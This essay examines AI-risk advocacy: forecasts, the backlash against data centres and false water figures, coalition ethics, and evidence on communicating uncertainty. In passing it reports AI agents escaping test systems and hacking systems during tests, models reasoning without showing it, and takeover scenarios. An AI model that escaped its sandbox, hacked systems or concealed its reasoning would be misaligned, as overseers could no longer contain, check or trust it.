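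Another reason is that people on both sides may have expected the same progress. In *Why AI Won't Kill Us by 2030, and Probably Ever*, Kaveh (2026), a physicist, always assumed that superhuman machines were possible. Kaveh objects to the last part of *AI 2027* because moving materials around the world and coordinating a secret global attack would take much longer than the scenario allows. A new mathematical proof therefore can't show whether Kaveh or Kokotajlo is right.

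Evidence about AI's behaviour is more relevant. *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien, 2026), published in September 2026, reviews the first year after Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published their book of the same name. It points to a model with the hacking ability of a national government and to agents that escaped OpenAI's test systems that summer. These events bear on the steps about aims and safeguards, and they make Jones's statement that none of the feared loss of control "has come to pass" too strong. But authors reviewing their own book will naturally notice the events that fit it, and none of these events shows that AI could or would kill everyone.

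In *We Won't Know the Answers to AI's Most Important Questions* (2026), the AI researcher Geoffrey Irving puts the chance that smarter-than-human AI kills everyone at about 50 percent, and doubts that anyone can settle the question in time. If he is right that the answer will come too late, a good forecasting record can help people decide whom to listen to, but it can't replace evidence about the later steps.

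### Was there a backlash in 2024?

Weiss-Blatt argues that the movement frightened people in 2023, used the fear to demand strict laws, and then lost influence as those who had listened came to regret it. Her main example is SB 1047, a California bill that would have made developers of the largest models liable for some disasters. Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it in September 2024 and asked for rules based on evidence. Gabriele Mazzini, the lead author of the EU's AI Act, said the law might have set its requirements too high. A bipartisan group in the US House found little evidence for restricting openly published models.

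There was an organized backlash against AI regulation, but it isn't evidence of a crying-wolf effect. Investors, start-ups and academics campaigned hard against SB 1047. Most of them objected to the bill's cost and wording, which they could have done even if nobody had ever mentioned extinction. Mazzini was worried about legal uncertainty for European companies, and the European Commission had proposed the AI Act in 2021, well before the letters. A year after vetoing SB 1047, Newsom signed a narrower safety law by the same state senator.

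### Have people stopped listening?

In 2023, some people in the movement feared that it had succeeded too soon. They worried that if AI in 2028 was useful and had caused moderate harms but no extinction, the 2023 warnings would look silly just as the real danger approached. Political leaders who had taken a risk by speaking up would be embarrassed and harder to persuade again. Others replied that AI would keep improving so impressively that nobody would think the warnings foolish.

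So far the second group seems closer to right. The polls from autumn 2026 show widespread worry, and many company leaders and researchers now want governments to prepare for a slowdown. The Future of Life Institute lists 134,015 signatures on its 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence, about four times as many as on the pause letter, although a prohibition goes much further than a pause. Online signatures are a crude measure of public opinion, because a better-funded campaign can collect more of them even if opinion hasn't changed.

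Researchers have not lost interest either. *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot* (Alexander, 2026) cites a 2024 survey of 1,580 researchers in which more than half gave at least a 10 percent chance of extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power. The median was therefore no lower than in the 2023 survey, so concern had evidently not fallen by the time Roose described a crying-wolf problem.

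The evidence of disbelief is anecdotal. In *Why don't people take the AI prophets of doom more seriously?*, Wennerberg (2026) describes asking at a book event why campaigners against extinction and campaigners against data centers have so little to do with each other. The audience laughed. Jones says that citizens no longer know what to believe. Both put much of the blame on how people deliver or report the warnings, and critics such as Jones also suspect that the warnings are a sales pitch. Those suspicions could make a warning less credible even if no earlier warning had proved false.

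No published poll appears to show that false alarms have made people less concerned about AI, but they could still have had that effect, because concern might have been higher without them. A survey could test this, ideally before more deadlines pass, by reminding half its respondents about GPT-2 and the low thresholds before asking everyone how much they trust new warnings.

Several forecasts by AI safety researchers can soon be checked. Wennerberg reports that in November 2026 the safety researcher Buck Shlegeris wrote that there was "maybe" a 20 percent chance that within a year misaligned AI would leave people dead, enslaved or caught up in the damage. According to Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, Paul Christiano, another safety researcher, thinks an AI takeover is possible within 6 to 12 months. If 2027 passes without such a disaster, that would be only weak evidence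 against forecasts like these, since Shlegeris gave an 80 percent chance that nothing so bad would happen. Lifland and colleagues think AI will probably replace human researchers in 2027, so a year without that change would be stronger evidence against their forecast. But their forecast assumes that nobody deliberately slows AI down, so it can't be tested if governments or companies heed the warning and do so.

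## Should AI safety ally with people who hold claims it thinks false?

The most visible American opposition to AI in 2026 comes from residents of hundreds of counties and towns who are trying to keep out data centers, the buildings full of computers that train and run AI systems. Campaigners who want to slow AI down for safety reasons have an obvious motive to join them, since AI needs those computers. But some of the most popular arguments against data centers, especially those about water, are exaggerated or false.

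### How fast the opposition grew

In August 2025, 43 percent of Americans supported a data center near their home and 42 percent opposed one, according to a poll by the climate news site Heatmap reported in Pluribus News' *Data centers plunge in popularity as energy costs rise*. A year later, 75 percent of registered voters were opposed, most of them strongly, according to NationofChange's *Three-quarters of Americans would oppose a data center near their home* (2026).

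Other pollsters got different numbers. The table adds results from Change Research's *Opposition to Data Centers Has Grown Sharply Since 2025*, from a Milltown poll in Axios' *Data centers become the face of AI backlash* (2026), and from the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Opposition to local data centers rises sharply*.

| Pollster | Date | Opposed to one nearby |
|---|---|---|
| Change Research | March 2025 | 26% |
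| Heatmap | August 2025 | 42% |
| Milltown | June 2026 | 34% |
| Annenberg | June–July 2026 | 61% |
| Heatmap | August 2026 | 75% |

The gap between the Milltown and Annenberg results is too large to be chance, so the wording or the choice of respondents must have mattered. But Heatmap and Annenberg both found a steep rise from an earlier result. Annenberg's figure went up 12 points in four months.

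More than 530 counties and towns have restricted or banned data centers, NationofChange reports. Resilience's *Communities are winning the fight against AI data centers* (2026) cites a Heatmap estimate that local campaigns led to the cancellation of at least $260 billion in projects between January and October. That figure is a poor measure of how much computing the country lost, because a developer who gives up on one town may build in another.

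Both parties are involved. In August the Republican governor of Texas, Greg Abbott, told regulators to stop approving grid connections for data centers until the state finished an audit, according to Truth on the Market's *The Data Center Chessboard Has No Pause Button* (2026).

New York went furthest. On 4 June 2026 its legislature passed the Responsible Data Center Development Act, which would impose a one-year halt on state permits for new data centers that draw 20 megawatts or more, according to Davis Polk's *New York State enacts data center moratorium* (2026). Governor Kathy Hochul did not sign it. On 14 July she issued an executive order that pauses permits for up to a year, but only for data centers of about 50 megawatts or more. The order cited nearly 12 gigawatts of requests to join the state's grid, according to DLA Piper's *Executive Order pauses DEC permits for data centers in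 New York* (2026).

The order is still in force. The Act was unsigned on 10 November, according to *Gonzalez renews data center bill push* (2026), from the local news site FingerLakes1. Dalban (2026) reported in *New York Lawmakers Say the State’s Data Center Moratorium Doesn’t Go Far* that it was still on its way to the governor's desk on 2 December. The law firm Hodgson Russ, in *Governor Hochul Signs First Statewide Data Center Moratorium in the U.S*, thought Hochul would probably veto the Act by the end of the year. New York's moratorium therefore depends on the governor's order, which she could withdraw.

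### How much water do data centers use?

Computers give off heat, and many data centers remove it by evaporating water in cooling towers. Lawrence Berkeley National Laboratory estimated that American data centers consumed about 66 billion litres this way in 2023, or roughly 48 million gallons a day. The whole country withdraws about 322 billion gallons a day from rivers, lakes and wells, by the US Geological Survey's count for 2015. The share is:

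48 million ÷ 322 billion ≈ 0.015 percent

The comparison somewhat understates data centers' impact, because much of the water that other users withdraw flows back into rivers, while the water that data centers evaporate does not. Companies have also built many more data centers since 2023. But even if data centers used five times as much water, they would account for less than 0.1 percent of withdrawals.

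Counting the water that power stations use to supply data centers would raise the total about twelvefold, to nearly 0.2 percent. Jonathan Koomey, who has studied the question with the Berkeley laboratory, told Molly Taft of WIRED that he increasingly thinks this water should be left out, because people rarely count it for other industries. Taft also notes that America's 16,000 golf courses may each use 100,000 to 2 million gallons a day. Even at the low end, they would use over thirty times as much water as data centers consumed directly in 2023.

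Many people have heard that writing one email with AI uses a bottle of water. Sam Altman, who runs OpenAI, has said that an average ChatGPT query uses about a fifteenth of a teaspoon, so a half-litre bottle would cover some 1,500 queries. He didn't explain what an average query was or whether the figure included training the model. Outsiders can't easily check the figure, and companies have an interest in reporting a low one.

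### The thousandfold error

The journalist Karen Hao made the best-known mistake about AI and water in *Empire of AI*, a 2025 book critical of the industry. She wrote that a data center Google planned in Cerrillos, near Santiago, Chile, could use more than a thousand times as much water as the local population. Hao (2025) corrected this on 17 December 2025 after a reader, Andy Masley, questioned it.

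Google's environmental report said the data center could draw 169 litres a second, which comes to about 5.33 billion litres a year. Hao took the residents' water use from a Chilean government document that gave its figures in litres when they were really in cubic metres, each of which is 1,000 litres. The two calculations are:

- with the wrong unit: 5.33 billion ÷ 5.10 million ≈ 1,045
- with the right unit: 5.33 billion ÷ 5.10 billion ≈ 1.05

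Dividing by the population would have exposed the mistake. Cerrillos has about 88,000 residents, so the wrong unit implied that each used 0.16 litres a day, less than a glass, for drinking, cooking and washing. The right unit gives about 159 litres. Hao took full responsibility for not checking this and thanked Masley. The corrected sentence says the data center could use more water than all the residents of Cerrillos.

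Hao also corrected the book's description of a global estimate. Researchers at the University of California, Riverside, had projected that AI could account for 1.1 to 1.7 trillion gallons of water withdrawals a year by 2027. The book said AI would "consume" this water, but some of the water withdrawn goes back to the source.

Critics object that even the new comparison uses the most water Google would have been allowed to take, not what it would normally use. Hao answers that nobody agrees on how much to subtract, and that companies sometimes ask for more later. In Aragon, Spain, Amazon asked to raise the limit at its three data centers by 48 percent. "Could use" is accurate, but readers may still mistake a maximum for a forecast. The Cerrillos limit is about 3.9 million gallons a day, while the Google data center that uses the most water, in Iowa, used about 2.7 million a day in 2024. Google's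 actual use in Cerrillos would probably have been below the limit, though still very large for a town that size.

### Local shortages

Water is expensive to move, so one valley can run short while the country has plenty, and a national percentage doesn't show the local shortage. The Cerrillos data center could have doubled what the town's households were using, in a region where a drought had lasted almost fifteen years.

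Fengqi You, an energy systems engineer at Cornell University, told Taft that data centers' water use is not a nationwide crisis but will be "a big problem" in places already short of water. Koomey thinks people tend to exaggerate the environmental effects of computers, but says officials have to examine each project. A data center can save water by using more electricity for cooling, but this raises its power bill and usually its emissions. Some companies cool with treated wastewater instead of drinking water.

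Residents often can't find out which kind of data center they are getting. In 2022 a city in Oregon fought *The Oregonian* newspaper for months to withhold Google's water use figures, arguing that they were a trade secret. People are more likely to believe far-fetched figures when they can't get accurate ones.

Google halted the Cerrillos project after a court ordered the company to reconsider how climate change would affect the local aquifer. The project's opponents did not need a false figure. An AI safety group could have supported their case in good conscience, since the claim about the aquifer was specific to the place and the court could examine it.

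### Masley's case for keeping a distance

Masley runs an effective altruism group in Washington, D.C. Effective altruism is a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time, and many of its members work on AI risk. Masley is very worried about advanced AI, so readers ask why he doesn't let the false claims pass if they turn people against the industry. He answers in a long blog essay, where he says his opinions are speculative and he isn't very confident in them.

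He believes that most opponents of data centers object to the buildings themselves. When Heatmap let people explain their opposition in their own words, very few gave a reason that someone in AI safety would recognize as their own. Other polls are consistent with this. In Annenberg's survey, opposition to local data centers rose 12 points while the share of people who expected AI to be bad for the country stayed at 39 percent. Change Research told some voters that data centers power AI and told others that they simply store and process data, and local opposition was almost the same in both groups.

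These results explain the recent rise in opposition better than the opposition as a whole. Something other than changing views of AI drove the increase, and electricity bills are a likely cause. But only 8 percent of the opponents in Milltown's poll said they knew of a data center near their home, so many were not reacting to noise or a local water shortage. Taft suggests that people who never think about the water in a burger are angry about data centers because they don't accept that AI is worth the resources it uses, which is a judgement about AI even if it has nothing to do with extinction.

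Masley also worries that false environmental claims encourage people to believe AI is useless. In his experience, people who think a single prompt is shockingly wasteful find it hard to believe that it could do something powerful, so they never consider whether more powerful systems might be dangerous. Polls give some reason to doubt that this is common. One found that 75 percent of the public opposes a data center nearby, and a Quinnipiac poll in September found that 73 percent is at least somewhat concerned that AI could threaten human survival. The polls were of different groups, but if both figures are right for the public as a whole, at least 48 percent of people hold both views. Being somewhat concerned is a low bar, but many people who oppose data centers evidently worry about AI too.

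Masley also worries that voters may see a politician who bans data centers as tougher on AI companies than one who wants to regulate the models. Once a ban has passed, a bill on dangerous models could look like an unnecessary second AI law. Masley admits that the public might get both laws, and no poll appears to have tested whether one reduces demand for the other.

Masley's main argument is about reputation. People in AI safety already ask the public to believe something that sounds like science fiction. Almost nobody can check their claims about superintelligence, so a listener who catches them using a bad statistic about water, which anyone can check, has good reason to dismiss those claims too. Masley adds that bad arguments attract people who don't mind bad arguments, and that such recruits would harm a movement whose work is judging uncertain evidence. As far as he knows, no AI safety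 group uses the false water claims and nobody senior has asked him to keep quiet, so he is defending what the movement already does.

Masley has built his public reputation on correcting such claims, so he benefits if accuracy is the best strategy. He also goes well beyond the water figures when he says that people who knew all the costs and benefits would usually choose to let data centers be built. Someone could accept all his arithmetic and still prefer a quiet town to the tax revenue.

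### How much would a state ban delay AI?

If bans only move data centers around, AI safety would gain little from an alliance. Masley writes that companies rarely fight local opposition and usually build elsewhere. He adds that the most advanced models are trained at perhaps a dozen sites, and he knows of no ban that has stopped one. Most of the blocked projects would have run finished models for customers instead of training new ones. In that case, a ban makes AI slower and more expensive to use but doesn't delay the next model.

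Masley supports this with an estimate from Arvind Narayanan, a computer scientist at Princeton University, that a one-year ban in one state would delay AI by about 5 to 10 hours. Masley does not give the calculation behind the estimate.

Suppose that the world's AI computing capacity doubles every year, that progress depends entirely on capacity, and that the state would have received 1 percent of the new capacity. If nobody builds it elsewhere, the world ends the year with 1.99 times its original capacity instead of 2 times. The delay is the time needed to make up the difference:

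log₂(2 ÷ 1.99) × 365 days ≈ 2.6 days

A delay of 5 to 10 hours fits a state that would have received roughly 0.1 percent. For a state due to receive 10 percent, the delay is about 27 days. Narayanan's figure could therefore be far too low for a state like Texas, where companies build a lot. But these delays are upper limits, because companies would build much of the blocked capacity elsewhere. Masley's conclusion also holds even if the estimate is ten times too low. It is less certain if several large states act together, because companies would have fewer other places to build.

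Some opponents of data centers have noticed the same weakness. The AI Now Institute's *Enact a Federal Moratorium on New Data Centers* reports that after people in Memphis objected to a project, its developer moved it just across the state line, where the same residents still breathed its emissions. AI Now, a research group critical of the industry's power, therefore calls for a national moratorium. Brookings' *Data center moratoriums are not a substitute for oversight* agrees that local measures will not slow building nationally, but recommends that officials use the time a moratorium gives them to collect data and make companies more open.

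### The case for a broad coalition

Campaigns often win with partners who want the same law for unrelated reasons. The economist Bruce Yandle called such partners "bootleggers and Baptists," because American Baptists supported bans on selling alcohol out of conviction, while bootleggers gained from the bans by selling it illegally. Neither group had to persuade the other. By this reasoning, an AI safety group can support a pause on data centers without asking why other supporters want one.

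The campaign against GM food is an encouraging precedent. In 2023 a researcher who had joined several AI protests looked for lessons in it by reading the history and surveying six historians. The researcher found that a handful of protesters could attract a lot of press coverage and that the range of groups involved, from farmers to churches, had helped. Events with no logical connection to GM crops, such as the BSE epidemic and the cloning of Dolly the sheep, had changed public opinion quickly. The researcher also advised AI protesters to talk less about probabilities and more about injustice, because people rarely march against a 10 percent risk unless a company is imposing it on them.

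The researcher was selective about partners, however. Artists looked promising because they also wanted to restrict models trained on material from the internet, and their copyright lawsuits, if successful, could make such models harder to build. Groups that campaign against biased algorithms looked much less promising, although a pause might have served them too. One of them, the Algorithmic Justice League, had called concern about extinction "corporate-funded junk science." If allies spent their time quarrelling in public, they might achieve less than they would without a coalition.

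Europe's restrictions on GM outlasted the health claim that had helped the anti-GM campaign win support for them. A coalition can therefore win a policy with the help of a false claim and keep it after the claim is discredited. Someone who cared only about stopping data centers might conclude that accuracy doesn't matter much.

But a government that has banned a GM crop can leave the ban alone. Most proposals for safe AI require officials to keep asking experts whether new models are dangerous, and to believe the answer even when acting on it is expensive. The AI safety movement supplies many of those experts, so it has more to lose from a reputation for bad numbers than the campaign against GM food did, which only needed farmers not to plant the crops.

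### From town bans to a national halt

Local bans could matter more if they led to a national one. In Europe, a patchwork of national GM bans gave companies a reason to support EU-wide rules, which turned out to be strict. Axios' *New York offers Democrats a roadmap for data center fight* (2026) suggested that other governors might copy Hochul's order. In Milltown's poll, 49 percent of Americans supported a moratorium on new data centers and 16 percent opposed it.

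The same pressure could also produce a weak law. A company facing hundreds of different local rules might ask Congress for a single permissive law that overrides them. The researcher who studied the GM protests doubted that American states would push each other towards stricter AI rules, because companies can threaten to leave, and the Memphis project shows that data center developers sometimes do.

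In March 2026 Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez introduced matching bills to halt data center projects until Congress passes comprehensive AI regulation, according to Built In's *These States Are Slamming the Brakes on Data Centers*. That condition makes the bills attractive to people in AI safety because it turns opposition to data centers into pressure to regulate AI itself. Sanders has also presented AI as powerful rather than useless. When he announced the plan, he said the world was at the start of the most profound technological revolution in its history.

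In Reason's *AI Relies on Data Centers* (2026), Kevin Frazier of the Abundance Institute objects to the bills because a national halt would take the decision away from towns, including those that want a data center. *Sanders’s Data Center Moratorium Is Risky Strategy for AI* opposes the plan on safety grounds. It argues that existing data centers would keep running and companies would get more out of them, so a year-long freeze might delay the most advanced AI by only a few months. The post adds that China would not stop at all, and it raises the question of what Sanders would do with the extra time.

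A few months could be valuable if governments used them to write rules or inspect models. A freeze that simply expired would leave companies with money saved and construction sites ready. Masley says he could be badly wrong mainly if the backlash leads to a national moratorium, together with strict export controls that keep China from catching up. He thinks that might be good policy. His case against the alliance therefore depends partly on a political forecast, and the Sanders bills have little chance while President Trump backs new data centers.

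In September Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the separate ban on superintelligence. People can support one measure without supporting the other. A farmer worried about a well has no particular reason to care what a distant laboratory builds, and a researcher who fears superintelligence might accept data centers that only run approved models.

### Partners who distrust the extinction claim

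The partners of AI safety campaigners would also have to put up with claims they think are false. Pull the Plug, which campaigns in Britain against harms from AI, including environmental damage, would seem a natural partner. On 8 October 2026 it published the essay in which Jones mocked the extinction warnings of Jacob Coxon and Evan Hubinger as "criti-hype," meaning criticism that advertises the product it criticizes. Jones wrote that Coxon had offered no evidence, and the page ends with an invitation to join a march.

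Jones signed the essay as a freelance writer, so it may not be the campaign's official view. The essay is also closer to the AI safety movement's position than its tone suggests. Jones calls the existential threat "very real" and gives the examples of AI building biological weapons or attacking power and water systems. The dispute is partly about style, since Jones objects to round numbers and apocalyptic language more than to the idea that AI could do terrible damage.

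The suspicion of motives would be harder to overcome. Jones thinks that when AI companies ask for regulation, they may be trying to burden smaller rivals. Some people in AI safety, including Hubinger, work for those companies, so activists who share Jones's view could distrust a safety law even if its text gave them what they wanted. If an AI safety group joined the march, the other marchers would have just read that its central argument was a sales pitch. The group could reasonably join anyway, as long as it did not expect the other marchers to defend that argument.

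### Sharing a goal, keeping quiet and repeating an error

Suppose a town council holds a hearing on a permit for a large data center. A resident says the data center would use a thousand times as much water as the town, and the audience applauds. An AI safety campaigner who also wants the council to refuse the permit knows that the data center would use about as much as the town does.

The campaigner can speak against the permit for other reasons without deceiving anyone. Sharing a goal with someone doesn't mean endorsing everything they say, and councillors know that people at a hearing have different motives. But the campaigner should probably be open about their own motives, because someone who talks only about noise and never mentions superintelligence may look dishonest if that concern comes out later.

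Staying silent about the water figure is harder to judge. Nobody expects speakers to correct everything other speakers say, but silence becomes misleading if the campaigner has signed a joint letter containing the number, or if a councillor asks whether it is right. It also matters how much the council's decision depends on the claim. If the council is about to refuse the permit because of the thousandfold figure, keeping quiet means accepting a decision that the campaigner knows is based on a mistake.

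Repeating the figure deceives people, and it is also bad tactics, because the industry already uses exaggerations about water to defend itself. Leaders of the AI Infrastructure Coalition, an industry group, wrote that data centers use less water than America's golf courses. That is a good answer to the claim that AI is draining the country, but it doesn't address the concerns of someone whose aquifer is running low. Campaigners who repeat the false claim make it easier for companies to avoid talking about real local shortages.

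The campaigner could also correct the resident, preferably before the hearing. Masley corrected Hao, who investigated, published the right arithmetic and still had a striking comparison to make. Experiments on corrections suggest that people often accept a new fact without changing sides, so the resident would probably keep opposing the data center. National opposition kept growing after Hao's correction, although probably few of the people polled had heard of it.

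Many opponents of data centers would welcome the help. The article in Resilience, which supports the local campaigns, urges them to rely on credible information. It cites reports that accounts in China had used OpenAI's models to produce material for a covert campaign about data centers, and that Russia and Iran had spread false claims about them. OpenAI has an obvious interest in that story, and the article says foreign campaigns are not entirely responsible for the conflict. Still, the local groups have their own reason to care about the sources of the figures they use.

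Disclosure rules would suit both groups. If every large data center had to report its water, electricity and computing use, residents could find out without a lawsuit how much water a nearby one was taking from their river. Governments could also more easily see where companies train the most advanced models, a task Masley considers simpler while training needs a few enormous sites. Either group could support such a rule without accepting the other's claims about water or extinction.

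## Does admitting uncertainty cost a movement support?

Even campaigners who never repeat a false figure must decide how much doubt to admit about the claims they believe. Explaining doubts takes time in a short interview and gives opponents something to quote. But if campaigners leave them out and the claim turns out to be wrong, they can look dishonest. Experiments suggest that admitting uncertainty usually reduces trust only slightly, though the effect depends heavily on how campaigners express it and whether the audience can check the claim.

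### Schneider's double bind

Stephen Schneider, one of the scientists who revised nuclear winter to "nuclear fall," described the problem to *Discover* in October 1989, when he was warning the public about climate change. He said that scientists owe people the whole truth, including "all the doubts, the caveats, the ifs, ands, and buts," but that they also want to reduce the danger, which requires public support and plenty of press coverage. "So we have to offer up scary scenarios," he said, simplify things for dramatic effect and "make little mention of any doubts we might have." He called this a "double ethical bind" that no formula could solve. Each scientist had to decide "what the right balance is between being effective and being honest," and he hoped "that means being both."

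Critics often quoted the middle of this passage without the end. In March 1996 the economist Julian Simon quoted Schneider in *APS News*, the newsletter of the American Physical Society, as saying "Scientists should consider stretching the truth." Schneider had never said this, and Simon admitted the error to the editor after the issue was printed. Schneider replied in the newsletter that even Simon's corrected version misrepresented him. He wrote that critics almost always cut the last sentence and the words "double ethical bind," and that he had been complaining about soundbites, not recommending exaggeration.

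When Crooked Timber's *Google and the quote doctors* (2005) printed the full passage, the first reader to comment still thought it supported unethical behaviour. "We have to" could describe what journalists demand or what scientists should do, though the passage's last sentence makes the first reading much more likely.

In his reply, Schneider also recommended that scientists use metaphors that convey both urgency and uncertainty, and write longer pieces where people could find the caveats. He said scientists who give a probability should explain what it is based on and whether it is subjective. They should also tell audiences that the likelihood of a danger is a scientific question, while what to do about it is a choice about values. This advice is practical only if the public will tolerate some doubt, and researchers have since tested whether it will.

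### Ranges and vague doubts

Vague doubts do more damage than numerical ones, as van der Bles, van der Linden and colleagues found in *The effects of communicating uncertainty on public trust in facts and numbers* (2020). In the first of their five experiments, 1,122 people read a short text about unemployment in Britain, tigers in India or global temperatures. Some saw only an estimate, such as 1,484,000 unemployed people. Others also saw a range, in this case 1,413,000 to 1,555,000. A third group read that the estimate was uncertain and "could be somewhat higher or lower." These are the average ratings on a seven-point scale:

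| What people read | Trust in the number | Trust in the report's writers |
|---|---|---|
| Estimate alone | 4.52 | 4.55 |
| Estimate with a range | 4.31 | 4.58 |
| Estimate with a vague doubt | 3.51 | 4.19 |

The differences between the first two rows are small enough to be due to chance. Across four experiments combined, a range lowered trust in the number by 0.15 standard deviations, and a vague statement of doubt lowered it by 0.55. A range hardly changed trust in the source.

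Showing even a wide range around a number did little to reduce trust in it. In one experiment, people who read that unemployment had fallen by 116,000, with a range of 17,000 to 215,000, trusted the number about as much as people who saw no range. The researchers also ran a test on the BBC News website with 1,531 readers, and those who saw a range around the unemployment rate noticed the uncertainty but did not trust the figure or the statisticians significantly less.

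A sea level forecast is more like a risk movement's claim than an unemployment count is. The Stanford News article *Stanford research shows how uncertainty in scientific predictions can help and harm* (2019) describes an experiment by Lauren Howe and colleagues with 1,174 American adults. Some read that the sea would rise by about 4 feet in a century, while others also read that the rise could be as little as 1 foot or as much as 7. The share with high trust in scientists was 7.9 percentage points larger in the group that read the range.

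Half of the participants then read that storm surges could make the effects worse "in unpredictable ways." This more than cancelled the benefit of the range, leaving the share with high trust 4.9 points below its level among people who had read only the best estimate. An honest warning about AI may have to include a similar admission, since nobody can put firm limits on what a superintelligence would do. The experiment suggests that this would reduce trust, but not by a great deal.

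### Confident advisers who turn out to be wrong

Confidence is persuasive until people see a mistake. In one experiment in *Calibration trumps confidence as a basis for witness credibility* (Tenney, MacCoun and colleagues, 2007), people judged two witnesses to a car accident. According to the British Psychological Society, they found the confident witness more credible at first, but found the less confident one more credible after learning that both had been wrong about what they were doing earlier that day. From later experiments with opposing witnesses, MacCoun, Spellman and Tenney concluded that a witness's credibility depends on whether the witness had good grounds for what they believed.

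Sah, Moore and MacCoun (2013), in *Cheap talk and credibility*, tested advice that could win people money. They asked 184 participants to guess strangers' weights from photographs of their heads and shoulders, with better guesses improving the chance of a $100 prize. A fictional adviser suggested a ten-pound range for each person and was either about 95 percent or about 30 percent confident. Participants then saw the true weight. Some advisers were right five times in a row and others were wrong five times in a row. Participants rated their credibility on a five-point scale:

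| Adviser | Right every time | Wrong every time |
|---|---|---|
| About 95% confident | 4.00 | 2.23 |
| About 30% confident | 3.67 | 2.84 |

Sounding confident gained an accurate adviser 0.33 points and cost an inaccurate one 0.61. If a single forecast worked the same way, confidence would improve an adviser's expected rating only if the chance *p* of being right were high enough:

0.33 × p > 0.61 × (1 − p), so p > 0.65

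The ratings did not match people's behaviour exactly. Participants moved their guesses further towards advice when it was accurate, but the adviser's confidence did not significantly affect how far they moved.

In a second experiment, with 377 people, the researchers hid the true weights from some participants, who then could not tell good advisers from bad ones. Confidence now had a large effect. These participants moved 93 percent of the way towards a confident adviser's estimate and 60 percent of the way towards an unconfident one's. Another group could give up a lottery ticket to check the adviser's accuracy. Among those with an unconfident adviser, 53 percent checked at least once, compared with 35 percent of those with a confident adviser.

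These results give campaigners an incentive to sound certain about claims that nobody can check. Nobody can check the extinction claim in advance, so a campaigner who sounds confident about it will probably persuade some people and cannot easily be shown to be mistaken. A forecast that AI will replace human researchers in 2027 is much riskier for the forecaster because everyone will see whether it comes true. A campaigner who cared only about persuasion would therefore also be vague about anything checkable, and listeners would then have no way to judge whether the campaigner was reliable.

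### Tests of messages about AI

Most researchers who test messages about AI have studied what to warn about rather than how confidently to say it. In October 2025, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues asked 1,063 Americans which messages would make them most likely to act, for example by signing a petition (*From Catastrophic to Concrete*, 2025). They wrote 18 messages on six themes and showed each person 15 sets of four. The person picked the most and least compelling message in each set. Messages about jobs did best, followed by those about children, and messages about extinction did worst.

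The researchers want the public to demand AI regulation and conclude that campaigners should talk about everyday harms. But their method can only rank messages against each other, so a message could come last and still work. They also did not record whether anyone signed a petition. In their focus groups, people who cared deeply about jobs rarely connected the danger to politics and often thought retraining was their own responsibility, so the most popular theme may not produce the most action. Campaigners who lead with jobs also replace one disputed claim with another, since the predicted mass unemployment has not happened so far.

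Extinction warnings can change what people believe. Hoes and Gilardi (2025) found in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* that headlines about catastrophe made people rate AI as more capable of causing one, by about a quarter of a point on a five-point scale.

A longer presentation may do more, at least for willing listeners. In March 2026 Nate Soares gave a short talk at Harvard on the case for expecting extinction, then answered objections from the physicist Greg Kestin and the audience. Before and after the event, 89 people estimated how likely AI was to cause extinction or a similarly permanent loss of human power if companies continued largely unimpeded (Kestin and Soares, 2026, *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event*). The median answer rose from the 40–60 percent band to 60–80 percent. Of the 15 people who had known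 a little about the subject, nine raised their estimates and none lowered them. Of the ten self-described experts, two lowered their estimates and none raised them.

This is weak evidence about the public. The audience had chosen to attend and was already very worried, there was no comparison group, and one of the two researchers was the speaker. The survey also came straight after the event, so the change may not have lasted.

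Support for policies seems harder to change than belief. UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025) summarizes an experiment by Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang on 2,440 American adults. They showed participants forecasts of job losses from "transformative AI" in 2026, 2030 or 2060, and showed a control group no forecast. Taken together, the forecasts made people more worried about unemployment, but the nearer dates generally worried them no more than the distant one. None of the dates increased support for limiting automation, retraining workers or paying everyone a basic income. This is the most direct evidence so far on whether an early date helps, and it suggests that it doesn't, though people might react differently to a date for extinction.

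Some advocates still warn of catastrophe but now leave it until the end of their message. Engagious' *Topline AI-related findings from conservative and liberal dial tests* (2026) recommends starting with current problems such as jobs and harm to children, then describing the Hugging Face hack, and then turning to future catastrophes. It reports that this sequence worked with conservative and liberal men and women in focus groups in July and August. Researchers would have to compare those groups with others that heard about catastrophe first to find out whether the order matters. A post on the Effective Altruism Forum gives similar advice in its title, *extinction risk is not the right first sentence*, and opens with residents of New Mexico facing a $165 billion data center.

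### Should advocates hedge?

Some AI safety advocates believe that hedged language cannot produce urgent action. A legislator who hears that experts disagree can easily justify waiting, as officials did with nuclear winter. Some advocates are also nearly certain of catastrophe, and Schneider's demand for honesty requires them to say so. Yudkowsky and Soares called their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, and they would have misled readers about their views if they had written that AI "may pose serious risks."

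Other advocates reply that confident dates damage the credibility the movement will need later. If campaigners announce a disaster for 2027 and the year passes without one, fewer people may listen in 2030, when the evidence could be much stronger. Careful wording may not protect them. *AI 2027* was carefully worded, but newspapers still treated the year in its title as a prediction.

The second group has the better case on dates. Menon and Zhang found no benefit from a near date, and the studies of advisers and witnesses found a clear penalty for confident mistakes. The first group is right to dislike vague hedging, which lowered trust in both the unemployment and sea-level experiments, but campaigners can avoid vagueness by giving a range.

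People who are uncertain about a danger can also make definite demands. An engineer who thinks a bridge has a 5 percent chance of collapsing this winter can demand that the city close it tonight. Knowing the odds may even help listeners make better decisions, as it did for the students who had to decide when to salt icy roads. Whether this works for AI is an open question, because nobody appears to have given people either hedged or confident warnings about AI, shown them that the forecast failed, and then measured whether they still supported the policy.

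### Giving a probability with its reasons

Philip Ball's complaint about Evan Hubinger's 10 percent estimate was that nobody knew where it came from. A campaigner could answer that complaint by publishing a low and a high estimate for each step towards extinction, with the main evidence beside it. The numbers in this example are invented:

| Step | Low | High | Main evidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI exceeds human ability | 70% | 95% | AI's recent results in mathematics |
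| It acquires unintended aims | 20% | 60% | Agents that hacked systems during tests |
| Safeguards fail | 20% | 70% | Models that reason without showing it |
| The result kills nearly everyone | 10% | 50% | Theoretical arguments only |

The totals are:

low: 0.70 × 0.20 × 0.20 × 0.10 ≈ 0.3 percent

high: 0.95 × 0.60 × 0.70 × 0.50 ≈ 20 percent

A critic can now see that the last step has the least support and dispute it without rejecting everything else. If new evidence changes one number, the campaigner can correct it openly and keep the rest.
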